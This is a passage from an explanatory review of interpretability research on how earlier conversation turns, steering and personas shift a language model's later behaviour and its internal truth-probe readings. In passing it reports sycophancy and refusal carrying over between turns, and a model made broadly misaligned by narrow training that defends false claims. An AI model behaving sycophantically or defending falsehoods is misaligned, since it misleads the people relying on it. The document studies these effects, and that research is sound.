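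Simhi and colleagues interpret the effect of shuffling as a sign that carryover needs a coherent conversation. The effect fits their account, but shuffling also separates questions of similar difficulty, so it would have lowered the trace in the invented example too. The same objection applies to the conversations that alternated between two topics, where the link between trace and angle also disappeared.

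Their repeated-question analysis addresses the problem more directly. They used only 200 questions, so that the same question came up in several conversations, and kept the questions that had followed both a turn with the behaviour and a turn without it. Any difference in the answers then has to come from the history. They ran this analysis only on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding up the published probabilities gives traces of 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 on both sets of factual questions.

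All six are above 1, which suggests that history has some influence. The refusal figures, though, exceed 1 by only 0.17 and 0.05, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 in the main analysis. Much of the apparent carryover in refusals probably came from the similarity of neighbouring requests. The comparison is rough because the main figures average three models and the published probabilities for repeated questions have no error margins. The analysis also doesn't isolate the effect of the preceding reply, because something earlier in the conversation could have affected both that reply and the next.

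### Inside conversations with one reply edited

Li and colleagues, whose experiments replaced single assistant replies with "Acknowledged", avoid this difficulty because they changed the history themselves. They also looked inside Qwen3-14B to see whether the edits that improved the final answer had anything in common. The user's later messages were the same with and without the edit, so they compared the hidden states at the end of each of those messages:

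divergence = 1 − cosine similarity

In conversations that contained both helpful edits and edits that left the score unchanged, the helpful edits changed later hidden states more, but by an average of only 0.0034 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0012 to 0.0057). Pooling all the edits without matching them reversed the gap, because the two groups came from different mixes of tasks.

None of the measures tested identified the influential replies on every task. The spread of changes through later hidden states clearly distinguished helpful edits only in programming. A shift in the model's attention to its earlier replies did so only in calls to software tools, and the amount of attention the edited reply received did not do so on any task. Another experiment tested whether copying an original hidden state back in would undo the benefit of an edit. On a task of describing data in words, two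 sets of conversations showed broadly similar patterns across layers, but the effects in the second set were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Probe readings from single conversations can be very noisy. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had two copies of a model debate a subjective choice and trained a probe to detect whether each agreed with the other. Within a conversation, the probe's reading changed direction at more than half of the turns, far more often than the models changed their stated opinions. A clear trend appeared only in averages over many conversations. They also report that models stated a new opinion before the probe's reading fully reflected it. Since the stated opinion comes from the hidden states, the probe must capture only part of what determines it.

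### Earlier replies as evidence

Carryover might occur because a model infers from past turns what kind of text it is continuing. Something similar happens when a context contains worked examples. Given "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", a model can continue "Italy →" with "Rome", although no instruction mentions capitals. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) in which hidden states represent the task that the examples share. These representations, known as task vectors or function vectors, give later tokens a compact summary of the examples. The model can also recompute this summary from the text.

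Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the process as updating a belief. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant said whether it would make various statements, always answering as one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the next answer was to match the persona.

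Let c be the persona and c′ its absence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after a history x satisfy

log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term is the model's starting tendency and the second is the evidence from the history. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering changes the first term and that examples add to the second, with each new example counting for less than the last. For N examples and steering strength m, this gives

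log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are numbers fitted to the model's behaviour.

To see what this implies, take the invented values b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, and let steering add 2.

| Examples | Chance of a matching answer | Chance with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 27% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% |
| 144 | 88% | 98% |

As examples accumulate, behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Steering reduces the number of examples needed for the behaviour to reach 50 per cent probability from 64 to 16. In the real data, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and the formula also predicted how many examples were needed to reach 50 per cent. The effect of a single earlier reply can therefore depend on how close the conversation already is to that point, which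 may help to explain why some histories seem to change nothing until behaviour shifts suddenly.

The close fit supports the claim that examples and steering add together more than it supports the claim that the model holds beliefs. When a language model converts scores into probabilities, a steadily growing difference between two scores produces an S-shaped curve. Any mechanism in which examples and steering each add to that difference would therefore produce much the same curve. The formula also describes average behaviour rather than single conversations, and it fails when steering is too strong.

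### A role or a changed belief

The reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' probe has two possible readings. The model may be playing a character and representing what is true for that character, as Lampinen and colleagues think. Or the conversation may have changed what the model treats as true in general. Replaying someone else's script can't decide between them, since a script could cue a role or serve as evidence. Other tests separate them better:

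| Test | Prediction if the model is playing a role | Prediction if its belief has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues each side in turn | The probe's reading switches with the side | The reading settles on one side |
| The model takes on the role of a critic | The reading returns to normal | The reading stays reversed |
| The user challenges a claim | The model gives it up easily | The model defends it |
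| A new question depends on the claim | The model uses its ordinary knowledge | The model reasons from the claim |

Lampinen and colleagues ran versions of the first two tests. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the measurement swung back and forth as the speaker changed. They also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user mentioned an evaluation and the assistant criticised its own earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras moved much of the way back but did not become positive. The debate result clearly favours the role-play interpretation. The incomplete recovery is harder to interpret, because one critical reply may not fully replace a role built up over a whole conversation.

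For the other two tests, the best evidence comes from personas rather than long conversations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin, using a truth probe on claims the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. With a system prompt, the model always took on the right identity, but the probe still classified the claims as false. Examples in the context also had little effect on the probe's results. Even after some extra training on in-character answers, the model defended such claims only 14 per cent of the time when challenged and reasoned from them 34 per cent of the time.

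A changed belief can produce quite different results. After narrow training made the same model broadly misaligned, it defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. The probe's readings also shifted much further. But training changes the weights, so this result doesn't show that a conversation could have the same effect.

It is unclear why a persona barely changed the readings of Sturgeon and colleagues' probe while a conversation reversed those of Lampinen and colleagues' probe. The placement of the claims can't fully explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put the claim in a user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the assistant's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with claims in the assistant's turn. The models and probes also differed, and a description of Darwin may be a weaker cue than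 a transcript in which the assistant has made the claims. Following the chakras conversation with the questions from the last two rows of the table would show whether the model relies on that conversation's claims outside the role.

A model's role can also drift when nobody has assigned it one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks hidden states along a direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. In conversations about philosophy or therapy, these states often started further from the assistant's end or moved away from it as the chat continued. In conversations about coding, they generally stayed where they were.

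Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" in a way that fits the role-play reading better than the word suggests. In their experiments, the examples changed how likely the model was to answer as a certain persona, not what it treated as true about the world. On either reading, the change lasts only as long as the conversation stays in the context.
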